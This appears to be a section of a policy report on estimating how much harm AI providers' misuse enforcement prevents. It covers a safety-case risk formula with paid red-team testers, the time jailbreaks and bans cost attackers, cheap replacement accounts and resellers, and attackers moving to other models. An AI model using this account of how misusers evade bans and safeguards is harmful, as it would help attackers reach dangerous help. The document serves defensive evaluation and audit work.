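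### Turning an attacker's effort into a risk estimate

A company could try to estimate how much harm its enforcement prevents without first working out its detection rate. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous from cases that rest on safeguards around a capable model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one that depends on safeguards. Their imaginary developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and proceeds as follows:

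1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how much time they spend getting past the safeguards.
3. The developer doesn't actually ban the testers. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team finds out how much time each ban should cost by trying to get new accounts.
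4. The developer combines these delays with expert estimates of how many people would attempt the attack and how long they would persist.

The last step uses a formula for yearly risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how the time people are willing to spend varies. Safeguards change *p*(*t*). If a novice makes *Q* requests a day without safeguards, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

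*p* with safeguards (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards (*r*/*Q*)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but *E*(*r*) days later, and some people give up before then. The model's contribution to risk is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk if the company had never released it.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten people a year attempt an attack. With an unprotected model, each needs 20 days to have a 10% chance of success, and half are willing to spend that long. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year. Safeguards raise the time needed to 60 days, because refusals and classifiers add 30 days and five bans add two days each. Only one person in ten will spend that long, so the expected number falls to 0.1. If 0.05 attacks a year would succeed without the model, the model with safeguards adds 0.05 a year.

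In this example, the safeguards prevent 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, even though anyone who persists for 60 days gets past them. The main advantage of the approach is that it considers how many attackers would spend the time needed to find a jailbreak, so the discovery of one doesn't by itself mean that the safeguards have failed.

### Testing the assumptions

The answer depends heavily on how long it takes to replace a banned account. If it takes an hour instead of two days, the attack takes about 50 days. If 15% of people will spend that long, expected attacks rise to 0.15 a year, and the model's contribution doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

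Replacement accounts seem to be cheap, at least for some users. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese resellers offered access to Claude at about 90% below the official price, even after Anthropic had introduced photo ID and selfie checks for some users. Some of these resellers may not supply the model they advertise, since researchers at Germany's CISPA security centre found that many of the 17 such services they examined supplied a different one. Even so, a ban delays some operators very little. Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days, and the operator of the virology platform was back within days of a ban.

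Clymer and colleagues' model covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it excludes an AI company with thousands of fake accounts. The safety case therefore has to show separately that novices are the only people the AI system could help to cause serious harm. Anthropic's biology cases make that harder to argue, because experts with harmful aims could ask for the same kinds of help as the scientists in those cases.

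The model also includes the assumptions that attempts are independent and that their number per year is fixed. Both are doubtful when one reseller relay serves many customers, because an operator who finds a way around a ban can save time for all of them. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They also let testers search for jailbreaks online and buy them, as a real attacker might.

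Safeguards can fail suddenly after release, so the imaginary developer keeps testing them and promises to correct a dangerous situation within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so the developer has enough time to respond. But a one-month response is far too slow for many cyberattacks. In one ShinyHunters break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach suits harms that take weeks of interaction, and not those that take only a few requests.

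The calculation is also a poor fit for propaganda and fraud. A company can't easily measure how long it takes to get a harmful request answered when every request is for an ordinary article or a friendly message. Even for the harms it suits, Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It may be most useful for ranking the uncertainties. In the invented example, a company would learn more by measuring how much a ban actually hinders a misuser than by improving a classifier's test score from 98% to 99%.

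### When attackers go elsewhere

If detected misuse falls after a company tightens its rules, the company can't tell from its own records whether the attackers gave up, moved to another provider, or found a way to avoid detection.

Zhipu switched from Fable to less protected models, and the virology platform used a competitor. Both are cases of displacement, in which the work continues on another model. Anthropic could still count each as successful enforcement on its own service.

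Suppose a company stops 100 malicious users. Thirty give up, 50 get the same help from a competitor, and 20 switch to a downloaded model that is half as useful. The company can truthfully report that it stopped 100, but the harm prevented is equivalent to stopping 40 completely (30 + 20 × 0.5). This sum leaves out the cost and delay of switching, which may matter a lot to someone working alone.

The safety case accounts for displacement in a way that can favor the developer. It compares the world with the company's model to the world without it, so if a competitor already offers equally useful help, the company's model appears to add little risk. This comparison is correct for a decision about one release. But if every company uses it, each can conclude that its model adds little risk because the others are available, even though the public faces the combined risk from all of them.

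Pushing a misuser to a weaker model can still be a success, as it was with the bird flu researcher. Some attackers clearly want the best models. The criminal group that stole keys from an AI vendor tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Keeping a model from such a group is useful even if the group goes on using another one. But a downloadable model may be good enough for translation or simple fake news, and in those cases a ban does little more than interrupt the user.

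Making misuse harder should count as success if it makes people give up, do less, or settle for a noticeably worse tool. Providers could measure some of this together. After a ban, the company could share its indicators for the banned operators with other providers and ask how many of those operators appeared on their services within three months. The count would be the minimum number who moved elsewhere, because it would miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model or to a company that doesn't take part.

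### What companies would have to publish

Ban totals and selected case studies aren't enough for outsiders to judge enforcement. The following figures would be much more useful if companies reported them separately for each kind of misuse. Otherwise, millions of bans for fake accounts could hide a poor record on surveillance or weapons.

| Figure | What outsiders could estimate from it |
|---|---|
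| Test accounts planted, and the share caught | Detection rate for the behaviour that testers imitated |
| Confirmed outside tips, and how many concerned operations the company already knew about | Detection rate for operations that outsiders can see |
| Misuse found by searching old records, and how much of it the company had caught at the time | An upper limit on the earlier detection rate |
| Time and amount of use between the first violation and the ban | How much help users got before the company acted |
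| Banned operators who returned, how soon, and who noticed them | What a ban really costs an attacker |
| Share of all use that the company can't search afterwards | How much activity the other figures leave out |

A company could improve most of these figures by banning more people on weaker evidence, so it would also have to publish the share of bans that were wrongful, estimated from a random sample.

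Attackers would also read published detection rates, and a very low rate for one kind of misuse would encourage them to try it. A company could limit this risk by publishing broad ranges once a year and giving the details only to auditors. The auditors would need a broader scope than they usually get. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that task could confirm that the company runs its monitoring as promised and never examine how much misuse it misses.

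*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) asks for regular independent audits with enough access and large enough samples to produce meaningful results. It points out that after OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted a surveillance operation called "Peer Review", there was little public detail on whether the company's classifiers had worked. In such cases, an auditor could check the original logs to see when the first warning appeared, whether anyone acted on it, and whether the company would have found the operation without outside help.
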